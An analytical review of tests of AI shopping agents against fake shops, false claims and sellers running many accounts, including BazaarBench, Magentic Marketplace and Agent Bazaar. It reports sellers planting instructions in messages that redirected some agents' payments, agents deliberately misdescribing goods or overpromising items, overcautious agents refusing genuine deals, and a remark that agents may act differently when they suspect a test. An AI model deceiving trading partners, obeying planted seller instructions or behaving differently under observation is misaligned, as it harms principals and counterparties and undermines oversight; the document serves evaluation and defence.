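No proposal answers all four questions, and they answer the one about independence least well. An agent comparing five offers would need personhood credentials or delegation tokens to estimate how many different sellers made them, a directory to check who the sellers were, and escrow or a stake in case they didn't deliver.

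All the answers also assume that the issuer is not the other party to the deal. A platform that signs "verified bidder" badges can sign one for a bidder it has invented, and the signature will be valid. A signed bid from the runner-up would therefore help Amazon's advertisers check a price only if the bidder's credential came from an issuer that Amazon didn't control.

AP2 lets one company fill several or all of its roles. A marketplace could provide the shopping agent, the wallet, the shop and the payment processor. Its documents would then contain all the right signatures, but would show only that the company's own records agreed with one another. The agent should therefore count the independent organisations behind the signatures.

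### eBay's rule on outside agents

A credential doesn't give an agent permission to trade. In February 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to forbid "buy-for-me" agents, bots driven by language models, and any automated process that places orders without human review, unless eBay permits them. Meunier and Major let each website decide how to treat signed requests.

An agent without permission can still work out a maximum bid for the principal to enter, and eBay's automatic bidding will then bid up to that amount. The agent shouldn't imitate a human visitor to get around the rule, because that would misrepresent its identity to the platform. An agent that can't browse eBay also can't look for signs of shill bidding there, so the principal loses some evidence.

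## Shopping agents tested with fake shops and false claims

Few credentials describe shops, so an agent usually has to judge a shop by what it finds on the web. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (25 November 2026) reported a test of this ability. Slobodan Manic sent nine AI models on 6,156 shopping trips, and they bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it.

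If all nine models made the same number of trips, each made 684, and the eight other than Opus bought the fake on about 42% of theirs. Opus never bought it, which would be strong evidence that it rarely accepts fake deals of this kind. A model that bought the fake on an average of one trip in 200 would have had a 97% chance of buying it at least once in 684 independent trips. The evidence is weaker if the trips repeated a few scenarios, because a model that rejects a fake once will probably reject the same fake again.

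### What refusing costs

An agent that never bought anything would match Opus's score, so a test of fake deals also needs to measure how often each model completes a legitimate purchase. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents failed nearly half of the ordinary shopping tasks Visa gave them, with Gemini and Muse agents scoring highest. An agent that can't work a checkout page will also fail to buy from fake shops, and it will look cautious if the test counts only fake purchases.

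Suppose a trusting agent buys 95% of the genuine deals it meets and 37% of the fake ones. A cautious agent never buys a fake but completes only half of the genuine deals. As in the earlier example, a genuine deal gains the principal 10 and a fake one loses 40. Over 1,000 deals, the agents' results depend on how many are fake:

| Fake deals per 1,000 | Trusting agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
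| 10 | +9,257 | +4,950 |
| 100 | +7,070 | +4,500 |
| 500 | −2,650 | +2,500 |

The trusting agent does better until about 23% of the deals are fake. A principal who shops mainly at well-known stores could therefore lose money by switching to the agent that never buys a fake. An agent that rejected every fake and still completed 95% of the genuine deals would do better than both. Finding such an agent requires a test that includes genuine deals that look suspicious, such as a clearance sale at a small shop.

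### Shops that copy real brands

An obviously fake deal is easier to reject than a good copy of a real shop. On 26 November, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that scammers were using AI to produce such copies in large numbers. According to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), which retells the CBS report, the data company Spokeo had found 65 fake stores by 15 November. The stores imitated 60 brands, including UGG, L.L. Bean and Converse, and copied their logos, photos and product descriptions. Scammers can now build such a store in hours instead of days or weeks.

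Spokeo's figure covers only fakes, not the genuine shops that sell these brands, so an agent can't use it as a base rate. A study by Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, is more useful because it measured how often chatbots lead shoppers to such sites. In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and which regional websites they have. Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site.

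Perplexity included a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%, according to *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. If the three services gave equal numbers of answers, the other two together warned shoppers in about 3% of theirs.

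Podqi's "risky" category includes impostors, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which are harmless until a fraudster takes them over. The CBS report gives a higher figure from Podqi, with more than 18% of answers drawing on a fake, infringing or invalid site. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and neither measures how many shoppers visited a fake shop or lost money. Antipov notes that the rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of questions in the same month, so an agent that relied on the first round would soon have overestimated the danger.

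The chatbots gave risky addresses in 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional sites, and they sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. An agent should therefore check an address more carefully for a small brand's shop in another country than for a famous brand's main site.

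### Reading a shop's address

Perplexity told shoppers that us-stussy.com was the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed authentic goods there. The real site is stussy.com. Another fake site used converseshop.us.com, while the real Converse site is converse.com.

Software can catch both of these fakes without judging how the pages look, because the owner of a registered name controls everything to the left of it in a web address. Converse controls shop.converse.com, for example, but anyone could have registered us-stussy.com. The other fake is a name under us.com, whose owner has no connection with Converse. Spokeo's co-founder warned about addresses ending in .us, but this one ends in .com, so a filter that checked only for .us endings would miss it.

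A mismatch doesn't prove that a shop is fake, since some brands run regional shops under separate names. Suppose 90% of the shop addresses that a chatbot gives are genuine. Every fake shop has a different registered name from the one on the brand's main site, and so do 5% of genuine shops. A mismatch then lowers the probability that a shop is genuine from 90% to 31%, so too many of the mismatched shops are genuine for an agent to refuse them all.

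Next, the agent can look for a link to the regional shop on the brand's main site. If 90% of genuine regional shops with separate names have such a link and no fake does, a missing link lowers the probability that the shop is genuine from 31% to 4%. If the link is there, the shop is genuine unless somebody has tampered with the main site. As with a merchant directory, the agent should get the main site's address from an independent source, such as the product's packaging.

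Further warning signs on Spokeo's list are misspelt addresses, no corporate phone number or street address, prices that seem too good to be true, and warnings on ScamAdviser or from the Better Business Bureau. A warning from either is strong evidence against a shop, but a lack of warnings means little when the shop may be only a few hours old. A fraudster can also copy the real company's phone number and address.

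How strongly a low price suggests that a shop is fake depends on the season. Suppose 60% of fake shops offer half-price goods all year, while 5% of genuine shops do so in an ordinary week and 20% around Black Friday. A half-price offer is then 12 times as common among fake shops as among genuine ones in an ordinary week, but only three times as common around Black Friday. An agent that didn't adjust for the season would reject many genuine sales around Black Friday, when its principal most wanted to find them.

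### A company with no record

An agent can compare an impostor with the real company it copies, but an invented company has no original to check against. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) describes a test by the marketing firm Fractl that placed a made-up company beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended the made-up company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two more did so less often or with caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently identified the company as unverifiable and explained why it was leaving it out.

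Fable 5's result isn't open to the same doubt as results from a test that counts only fake purchases, because Fable 5 could leave out one company and still recommend the other five. But the test can't show how Fable 5 would treat an honest company that opened last week, which might be just as hard to verify.

"Unverifiable" is therefore a better description than "fake", provided the agent treats the two differently. If the principal wants a recommendation and five established firms do the job equally well, leaving out a sixth that the agent can't verify does little harm. If only the unverifiable firm sells the part the principal needs, the agent could look it up in a company register, pay through escrow or place a small first order.

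Chatbots can also repeat false claims they find about a new company. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, an experimenter invented a brand, gave it an official FAQ, and planted several seemingly separate sources about it. One was a fake investigation on Medium, a site where anyone can publish. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all favored the Medium article over the official FAQ and repeated its made-up founder and location. Another chatbot made nothing up but never used the brand's own website, which Ahrefs considers bad news for new brands.

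Trusting outside sources over a company's own statements is often sensible, since a fraudulent shop will describe itself as honest. The five chatbots were wrong to treat one unsupported article as a reliable outside source. The same mistake would let a seller ruin an honest rival by publishing a false warning that buyers' agents believe and pass on. An agent that finds a damaging article should look for evidence the author couldn't have produced alone, such as a court record.

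### BazaarBench, where agents buy and sell

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents on both sides of a simulated second-hand market mislead one another, deliberately or not, whereas shopping tests usually use a simple set of fakes made by the experimenter. Each market has 100 agents, each with an invented persona, goods to sell and something to buy. The goods and starting prices come from 20,367 items in a public eBay sample. Agents can search, send messages, make offers, arrange meetings or deliveries, and rate each other.

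The researchers first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, one with GPT-5.5 controlling every agent, one with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one with GPT-5.4-mini. They then made copies of each market at day 30. In each copy, they switched 20 of the 100 agents to the model being tested, left the other 80 on the original model, and ran the market for seven more days. The five tested models were the three above plus GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers tested each model in all three markets under ordinary instructions, under deadline pressure and under instructions to exploit other traders, for 45 runs in all.

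The simulator records what each agent owns, the condition of every item when it entered the market and every deal in progress. What sellers write in their listings goes into a separate record, so the researchers can compare claims with facts. They looked for six kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated quality | A seller lists a phone in "good" condition as "like new" | Compare the listing with the phone's original condition |
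| Item not owned | A seller lists a phone it doesn't have | Check the seller's inventory |
| Overcommitment | A seller promises one phone to two buyers, at $200 and at $210 | Compare the seller's deals with its inventory |
| Early confirmation | A seller asks the buyer to confirm a delivery 16 hours before it is due | An AI judge applies written criteria |
| Privacy or off-platform dealing | An agent gives out a phone number or asks for payment elsewhere | An AI judge reads the messages; stored labels show what photos reveal |
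| Unsupported reputation claim | A seller claims 200 five-star reviews, but its profile has none | An AI judge applies written criteria |

They also recorded which of five stages each failure reached. In the first example, the seller might only consider calling the phone "like new", or it might go on to try to create the listing. The platform might then accept the listing, a buyer might make an offer, and both sides might confirm the sale. Recording the stage separates a lie that nobody acted on from one that led to a completed sale.

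### What went wrong without bad intentions

Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. This is easy in the simulator because, as in sales arranged by message, accepting an offer doesn't reserve the item. Under deadline pressure, agreed deals rose by about a third, from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model tried more often to promise the same item to more than one buyer.

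Checking the seller's identity would not have revealed the double promise to either buyer, because the seller exists, owns the phone and may intend to deliver it to somebody. Each conversation can seem reasonable, and only the seller and the platform have records of both. A platform could prevent the problem by reserving an item when the seller accepts an offer. Where it doesn't, a buyer's agent can ask the seller to mark the listing as sold, and should not cancel its other options until the principal has the item.

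Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to ended with both sides confirming a sale even though the item was unavailable or worse than described. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4% on average, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per week, and most of the increase came from goods the sellers never had.

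With the same gain of 10 and loss of 40, an agent would have earned an average of 2.3 per deal buying from the ordinary sellers and lost an average of 6.7 per deal buying from the exploitative ones, if every other agreed deal had gone well. Some of those other deals were never completed, so these figures are too favourable to the sellers.

In each of those bad deals, the buyer had also confirmed the sale, and escrow doesn't help a buyer who confirms too early. The simulated buyers could inspect an item at a meeting, but the simulator has no inspection step for goods sent by post. A real agent can ask its principal to open the parcel and compare the phone with the listing before confirming the sale.

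The test also shows why a seller's record may be out of date. The 20 tested agents received the instruction to exploit others after the first 30 days, but kept their personas, goods and histories from that period. A buyer who looked up their profiles would have found a history from before the instruction. Principals can change an agent's instructions or model at any time, and its ratings may take a while to reflect the change.

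Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once. GPT-5.4's 55.5% comes from three runs, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The photos in the market are text descriptions, so the test can't show whether an agent would notice an edited picture. The evidence is stronger for the first three failures than for the last three, because once a false claim reaches another agent, the simulator's records are enough to determine whether the first three occurred, without the AI judge. None of the five models comes from Anthropic or Google, so the results can't be compared directly with Claude's in the shopping tests.

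### Magentic Marketplace, an earlier benchmark

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) tested AI buyers with several kinds of false claim. Researchers from Microsoft and Arizona State University created 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. According to ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025), the leading models of the time performed poorly when a search returned 100 results.

In one set of experiments, some businesses tried to win orders dishonestly. A restaurant might claim an award it had never won, invent thousands of satisfied customers or warn that its rivals' food was unsafe. Other businesses put instructions to the customer's agent into their messages, in the hope that it would obey them. The models differed:

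| Customer's model | Invented awards and reviews | Embedded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No effect | No effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strongest version had an effect |
| GPT-4o | Little effect | Redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Raised payments to dishonest businesses | Redirected all payments |
| Qwen3-4b | Raised payments to dishonest businesses | Redirected all payments |

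Newer models have superseded all of these, so the table is a poor guide to how today's agents would behave. It still shows that resistance to one trick doesn't imply resistance to another, since GPT-4o mostly ignored invented awards but followed embedded instructions. Designers should test their agents against both tricks and keep the payment limit outside the language model, so that no message from a seller can raise it.

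The customers also tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A quick reply is not evidence that a seller is genuine, because automated fakes can reply at once. An agent can remove this advantage by waiting a fixed time and then comparing the offers that have arrived.

Fake reviews deserve particular attention because ratings influence agents more reliably than other sales techniques do. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, tested eight common promotional techniques on four AI models, and only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. Scarcity claims and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects. A dishonest seller who knows this has much more reason to fake reviews than to add a false countdown clock.

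### Do any of these tests measure independence?

The tests measure different abilities, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another:

| Test | Can the agent spot a false claim? | Can it spot an impostor shop? | Does it notice a missing record? | Can it tell whether parties are independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manic's shopping trips | Tests an obviously fake deal | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | No |
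| Podqi | No | Yes, for chatbot answers | Partly, through invented regional shops | No |
| Fractl | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ahrefs | Yes, about a brand | No | Partly | Partly, for sources but not for sellers |
| BazaarBench | Yes, about goods and reputation | No | Yes, when a profile lacks claimed reviews | No |
| Magentic Marketplace | Yes, about awards and reviews | No | No | No |

BazaarBench doesn't test independence, although it has ratings, reputations and sellers who cheat. Each agent has one account, and none of the 31 actions in the simulator opens another. A seller can falsely claim to have 200 five-star reviews, but a buyer can catch the lie by opening the seller's profile. If the seller had 200 accounts, it could use them to post those reviews, and the profile would match the claim.

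Magentic Marketplace has the same gap, because its dishonest restaurants describe customers who don't exist but don't create accounts for them. An agent should ignore what a seller says about its own popularity, but this doesn't work when the praise comes from apparently separate reviewers, as it did on the ERC-8004 registry.

The Ahrefs experiment came closest, because one experimenter was behind several sources that appeared separate. But it measured whether chatbots repeated false statements, not whether they gave the sources less weight once they had evidence of a common author. It also involved no offers, bids or purchases.

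A direct test could use two versions of the same market. Suppose an agent wants a used camera worth about $250 and finds five listed for $300 to $320. In the first version, the sellers are five unrelated people, so the agent can reasonably take the prices as evidence that cameras have become more expensive. In the second, one person runs all five seller accounts, and the records show that they share a bank account. The agent should treat the five prices as one person's opinion and look elsewhere. The listings would have the same wording in both versions, so the agent couldn't pass by recognising a writing style.

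The agent must have some record that distinguishes the two versions, since Bara proved that the wording alone can't always do so. Agent Bazaar, a simulated market in which researchers trained a buyer to avoid one seller with many names, is closer to this design than any test in the table.

The third version would measure false alarms. Five unrelated sellers would again make the offers, but they would all use the same payment company and the same listing software. An agent that treated any shared detail as proof of a common owner would pass the second version but fail this one, because it would mistake honest, unrelated sellers for a single owner.

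## Agent Bazaar, where a buyer is trained to avoid a seller with many names

In *Agent Bazaar* (May 2026), Karten, Crow and Jin simulated a used-car market in which one seller trades under several names, then trained an AI buyer to avoid that seller. The paper also covers a second market, without fake sellers, in which shops undercut one another into bankruptcy.

### Twelve sellers, some with the same owner

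Each market runs for 50 rounds with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all played by language models. Buyers learn a product's true quality only after paying for it, as in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026).

| Quality | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Mint | $42,500 to $50,000 |
| Good | $27,500 to $40,000 |
| Fair | $14,000 to $26,000 |
| Poor | $2,500 to $9,000 |

One deceiver controls K of the twelve sellers. All of its cars are poor, but it advertises them as better. It writes its listings in five styles so that they don't look alike. A mint car is worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000. At a price of $46,000, a buyer gains $4,000 on a mint car and loses $41,000 on a poor one.

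After a purchase, the buyer can vote the seller up or down, depending on how accurate the description was. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes, and every name starts at 0.8. When one of the deceiver's names falls below 0.3, the deceiver drops it and opens another. If a new name counts as having eight good votes out of ten, at least six cheated buyers must vote it down before the deceiver drops it.

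The starting score makes fraud easier than it needs to be. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports it. Buyers in Agent Bazaar see only the level, so a name with no sales looks the same as one that has satisfied eight of its ten customers. If buyers also saw the number of votes, they could spot new names immediately.

The market is too easy in another respect, because only the deceiver opens new names after the first round. A buyer that could recognise newcomers could refuse them all without turning away any honest sellers. In a real market, the same policy would shut out every honest newcomer.

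### What a buyer sees

In each round, a buyer sees:

- up to five listings chosen at random, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, which the researchers hid in some runs
- its own last ten purchases, with an anonymous seller ID, the price, the true quality and the gain or loss
- the average quality of the cars it has bought.

The buyer can then bid on one car or pass. It doesn't see the sellers' names, when they joined, who owns them or which bank account gets the money. A sample prompt labels the listings with seller numbers. If sellers keep their numbers from round to round, the buyer can avoid a seller that has cheated it, but it can't tell whether sellers 3 and 7 have the same owner. The April thesis version of *Agent Bazaar* (Crow, 2026) describes buyers as relying on descriptions and pricing patterns to detect fraud.

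### Untrained buyers

Karten and colleagues first tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers without further training. All three models now have newer successors. Gemini 3 Flash played the sellers, and each setting was run three times. When reputations were visible, the deceptive seller took less than 5% of revenue with three names and 10% to 17% with nine. Buyers were also more reluctant to bid when there were more fake names, making about six bids per round with nine and about ten with three.

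The researchers conclude that models largely fail to keep such markets healthy, but the used-car figures are less bleak. If buyers had chosen at random and all cars had cost the same, a deceiver with nine of the twelve names would have taken about 75% of the revenue. Each honest name actually earned 15 to 27 times as much as each fake one. When the deceiver had three names, each honest name earned more than six times as much as each fake one. The deceiver's share seems to have risen because it had more names, not because buyers became worse at avoiding them.

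The buyer was also right to pass up some of the lost trade. If nine of the twelve sellers are fake and each seller has one listing, a buyer that sees five listings will see no car from an honest seller in 16% of rounds, and it should buy nothing in those rounds.

Still, the buyers missed an easy clue in the sellers' reputations. Honest sellers' scores stayed near perfect, while those of the deceiver's names fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer that refused every seller below 0.9 would have avoided most of the fakes without reading any descriptions. But every seller starts at 0.8, so that buyer would have had to wait for other buyers to raise the honest sellers' scores.

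### The "Skeptical Guardian" prompt

Next, the researchers gave buyers a "Skeptical Guardian" prompt. It lists the usual prices for each quality, warns that some sellers misdescribe their cars, and tells the buyer to weigh the description, the reputation and its own past purchases, and to pass if nothing is good value. With six fake names and Gemini as the buyer, the prompt reduced the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%. Buyers traded about as much as before, and their average result improved from a heavy loss to nearly breaking even.

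The buyer can't have relied on the price list alone. The buyer can use it to spot a car that costs too much for its claimed quality, but not a poor car advertised as mint for $46,000, because that is a normal price for a mint car. To avoid that car, the buyer has to notice the seller's bad reputation or remember earlier losses. Although Karten and colleagues describe the guardian as considering patterns across several listings, their sample prompt contains no mention that one owner may be behind several sellers.

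### Training the buyer

The prompt left a good deal of fraud, so the researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries out decisions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat decisions that earned a high one. They chose Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with nine billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. They showed the model 500 artificial examples to teach it the required answer format. It gives its decision directly, without writing out any reasoning first.
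2. They froze the model and attached a small set of adjustable parameters, equal to about 1.3% of its size. Only these change during training.
3. The model played one buyer in each of 16 markets, which lasted 40 rounds. Frozen copies of the untrained model played the other participants.
4. Each market produced a reward of 0.4 × detection rate + 0.3 × buyer surplus + 0.3 × market health. Surplus is what the cars were worth minus what the buyer paid, rescaled.
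5. The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, made decisions from high-reward markets more likely and those from low-reward markets less likely. A penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.
6. A curriculum made the markets harder as detection improved. The deceiver had three names while detection was below 50%. Markets with six names joined the mix above 50%, and markets with nine joined it above 70%.

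The researchers repeated steps 3 to 6 seven times, which gave the buyer 112 markets and 4,480 decisions to learn from.

The reward includes a separate term for detection, and other research suggests why profit alone might not be enough. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a similar-sized model to bargain purely for its own profit. The trained buyers got much better prices but also made more misleading claims. When neither side knew the other's price limit, they also became more credulous, by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This change was small but recurred in about ten training runs.

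A detection term creates the opposite risk. If the researchers count every fake listing the buyer passes over as detected, refusing every car earns the full 0.4 for detection. The average score per market levelled off at about 0.34. If that score is the reward in step 4, a detection rate of 92% contributed about 0.37 points, so the surplus and market health terms must have added up to slightly less than zero. The trained buyer was probably still losing money, and might have scored better by buying nothing.

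### A gain of four percentage points

Detection rose from 88% before training to 92% afterwards, and the trained buyer's rate of fake purchases was 11%. Its rate of honest purchases varied between 17% and 33%. Detection ranged from 87% to 95% during training, so the four-point gain is within the normal variation. The number of fake names rose from three to about seven over the same period, so keeping detection steady in this harder market may be an achievement. The size of that achievement depends on what "detection" means, and the paper gives no formula.

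If the score is the share of fake listings a buyer passes over, which is one natural definition, a high score takes no skill. A buyer sees five listings and can buy at most one, so a buyer that picks a car at random every round passes over 80% of the fake listings. That share rises to 88% if it buys at random in only 60% of rounds, and to 92% if it buys in only 40%. A buyer could therefore match the reported improvement just by buying less often.

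The purchase rates are ambiguous in the same way. If they are shares of rounds, the trained buyer bought a car in 28% to 44% of rounds, and 25% to 39% of those cars were fake. If the 11% is a share of purchases, only one car in nine was fake. Even then, at the mint-car prices above, the buyer would gain $356,000 on the genuine cars and lose $451,000 on the fakes over 100 purchases.

At those prices, a buyer should bid only if it is at least 91% sure that the car is as described. Such caution makes sense because passing over an honest seller costs the buyer $4,000, about a tenth of what a fake costs. But if escrow cut the loss from a fake to $1,000, the threshold would fall to 20%, and a buyer that stayed just as cautious would turn away honest sellers for little benefit.

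The buyer's caution can also lose honest sellers some sales. With seven fake names and one listing per seller, a buyer sees at least one car from an honest seller in 97% of rounds. If the trained buyer bought one in only 17% to 33% of rounds, it passed up about two-thirds or more of these opportunities. Some of those cars may have been overpriced, so some of the passes may have been correct. The reward doesn't measure false alarms directly, and a reader can't tell how many there were.

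Karten and colleagues report that their 9B model scored 0.79 overall after training, up from 0.47, and ranked first among 20 models. The overall score averages four components and also covers the market with bankrupt shops. Ignoring rescaling and any change in fake purchases, a four-point rise in detection adds only about 0.01 to it. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, so the ranking is little evidence that training helped the buyer recognise fake sellers.

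Seven rounds is also a short training run. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a larger buyer model to haggle for 60 rounds. Over the first twelve rounds, it learned to open with very low offers. Then it offered so little that sellers kept walking away, and it needed several more rounds to recover. The two set-ups differ too much to predict what more training would have done in Agent Bazaar, but a result after seven rounds can easily reflect a temporary stage of learning.

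### Does the buyer detect common control?

Every fake seller in this market offers a bad car, so a buyer that avoids misdescribed cars also avoids the deceiver, whether or not it has noticed that the sellers share an owner. The training doesn't test whether the model notices shared ownership either, because the model can only bid or pass and has no way to report that two sellers seem to be the same.

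If the deceiver were replaced with seven unrelated cheats who wrote the same descriptions, charged the same prices and earned the same reputations, the buyer would see the same information and should make the same choices. The results therefore can't show that the buyer detects common control. They support at most the more modest claim that it learned to be wary of bad deals.

For a single used car, that may be all the principal needs. It isn't enough when the goods are fine but the names are misleading, as with the five camera listings from one owner. In Agent Bazaar, a seller also can't use one fake name to praise another, because only a buyer who has bought a car can vote, a restriction that sellers on the ERC-8004 registry don't face.

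A buyer may struggle to tell from the listings alone that several sellers have the same owner. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models matched pseudonymous accounts with high precision, using what their owners had written. But people reveal interests and personal details in posts and conversations, while a car listing is only a few sentences long. In Agent Bazaar, the same model also writes both the honest and the fake listings, each in an assigned style, so the style reveals little about the owner.

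Researchers who look for shared operators usually rely on behaviour too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched the AI social network Moltbook for identical posts under different names, accounts active at the same times, names that differ only by a number, and accounts that reply to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 66% of 174,458 agents, and reviewers who checked 200 flagged accounts by hand judged 94% of the flags correct. Many of those flags came from bursts of posts less than a second apart, which show that software runs an account but not that it shares an owner with another account.

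A buyer in Agent Bazaar can't see posting times or names, so further training wouldn't teach it to use these signs. A principal using such a buyer should treat a refusal as a judgment about the deal. To find out whether sellers are connected, the principal needs to check payment and registration records separately. The principal also needs to limit the total amount at risk.

### Matched markets with different owners

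A better test would extend the camera example, in which two markets have identical listings but different owners. The same six cars would come from six owners in one market and from a single owner in the other, and the buyer could tell the markets apart only by platform records, such as payout accounts and registration times. Running the pair once with accurate listings and once with false ones gives four markets:

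| | Six owners | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate listings | Buy, and treat the six prices as separate evidence | Buy, but treat the six prices as one opinion and limit the total at risk |
| Misdescribed cars | Avoid the sellers the evidence counts against | Avoid all six once one has cheated |

A buyer that detects only bad cars would behave the same way in both columns. One that simply distrusts shared ownership would refuse the accurate listings in the top-right cell, even though those cars are as good as the ones in the top-left cell.

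The task must also make it matter whether sellers share an owner. For example, the agent could order four cars from four sellers, with a $5,000 deposit for each, when every owner has a 10% chance of disappearing with the money. The expected loss is $2,000 whether the sellers have one owner or four independent ones, but the chance of losing all $20,000 is one in ten with one owner and one in 10,000 with four. A good agent would look for sellers with different owners before paying the deposits, although each seller looks equally safe by itself.

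Some sellers should claim to be independent family businesses, and some of those claims should be false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to a piece of evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim. The agent should pass only if it relies on the records rather than the sellers' assurances.

### Deceivers the buyer has never met

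A buyer trained against a fixed opponent can learn that opponent's habits. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their buyer in markets where other agents keep adapting. When Liu and colleagues replaced their buyer's familiar seller with a stronger model, the buyer's reward, roughly the share of the available savings it captured, fell from 0.77 to 0.41. That was still more than twice what the stronger model achieved as a buyer, so much of the skill carried over. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer, the buyer's reward was only 0.12.

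For Agent Bazaar, the simplest new deceiver would drop each name after its first bad vote instead of waiting for its reputation to fall to 0.3. The names' reputations would then stay close to 0.8, removing much of the gap that gives them away. Another deceiver could sell good cars for 20 rounds before cheating. A third could use a separate bank account for each name but register all of them within the same minute. The experimenters should keep some of these deceivers out of training and let at least one learn from the buyer's refusals.

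### Markets with few fakes, or none

The curriculum begins with three fake names out of twelve, so the buyer never practises in an honest market. It may learn to assume that at least a quarter of sellers are fake. Suppose it recognises 90% of commonly owned sellers and wrongly flags 10% of independent ones. How far anyone should trust its flags depends on the market:

| Share of sellers with a shared owner | Share of flags that are right |
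|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 1% | 8% |

The test should therefore include all three kinds of market, plus one with no shared owners. In some runs the agent would know the base rate in advance, and in others it would estimate it from past deals. Comparing the two would show whether a poor result comes from misreading the records or from starting with the wrong base rate.

### Scoring probabilities, false alarms and money

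Before each decision, the agent should state the probability that two given sellers have the same owner. A standard measure for such answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the sellers share an owner and 0 if they don't. An answer of 80% scores 0.04 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so lower is better. The average score rewards calibration, which means that pairs given an 80% probability share an owner about 80% of the time.

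A low Brier score can still be uninformative. If one pair in ten shares an owner, an agent that always answers 10% scores 0.09 without looking at any records. The agent being tested therefore has to score below 0.09.

The agent should also have to beat its own performance without special instructions. Shao and colleagues found that following a rule is separate from improving. The two models that lost accuracy when told to count each source once obeyed that instruction in all 744 puzzles with independent reports. A third model obeyed in only 165 of them, yet its answers got better. A marketplace test should measure how close the agent comes to the right answer, not how faithfully it applies a rule such as "same bank, same seller".

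False alarms should be measured separately, as the share of independent sellers that the agent treats as connected. Those sellers should include some that merely use the same payment company. Money lost is the difference between the agent's result and that of a buyer who knew who owned every seller, and it has to include profitable deals that the agent refused.

The same measures could replace the detection term in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty based on its stated confidence, so a confident mistake lowers the reward more than a hesitant one. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. Agent Bazaar's buyer would have to change to be trained this way, because it currently gives neither reasons nor probabilities. The simulator records who owns each seller, so it could calculate the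 reward automatically.

None of this would be expensive to try. Swarms' *Open Agent Bazaar* is a free reimplementation of the market and its prompts, but it doesn't include the trained buyer. With one model call per participant per round, a market of 24 participants takes about 1,200 calls over 50 rounds. Shao and colleagues paid $99.45 for their main set of tests. The harder part is making the records realistic, with missing entries, shared offices and occasional typos. If the records look too tidy, an agent may suspect that the market is a test and behave differently than it would with real sellers.

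## Agents that took real people for simulated ones, or invented them

The trained buyer in Agent Bazaar practised only against software, so every seller it refused was simulated. An agent working in a real market can wrongly decide that the people it deals with are simulated too. Simulated businesses show how agents treat customers and suppliers they don't think are real. In a real shop, one agent invented a colleague.

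### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, created Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines. The customers and suppliers are software, so an agent would be right to suspect that they aren't real.

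The instructions encourage hard dealing by telling agents to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. A profile titled *Andon Labs* adds that the Arena prompt for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, threatened underperforming agents with shutdown.

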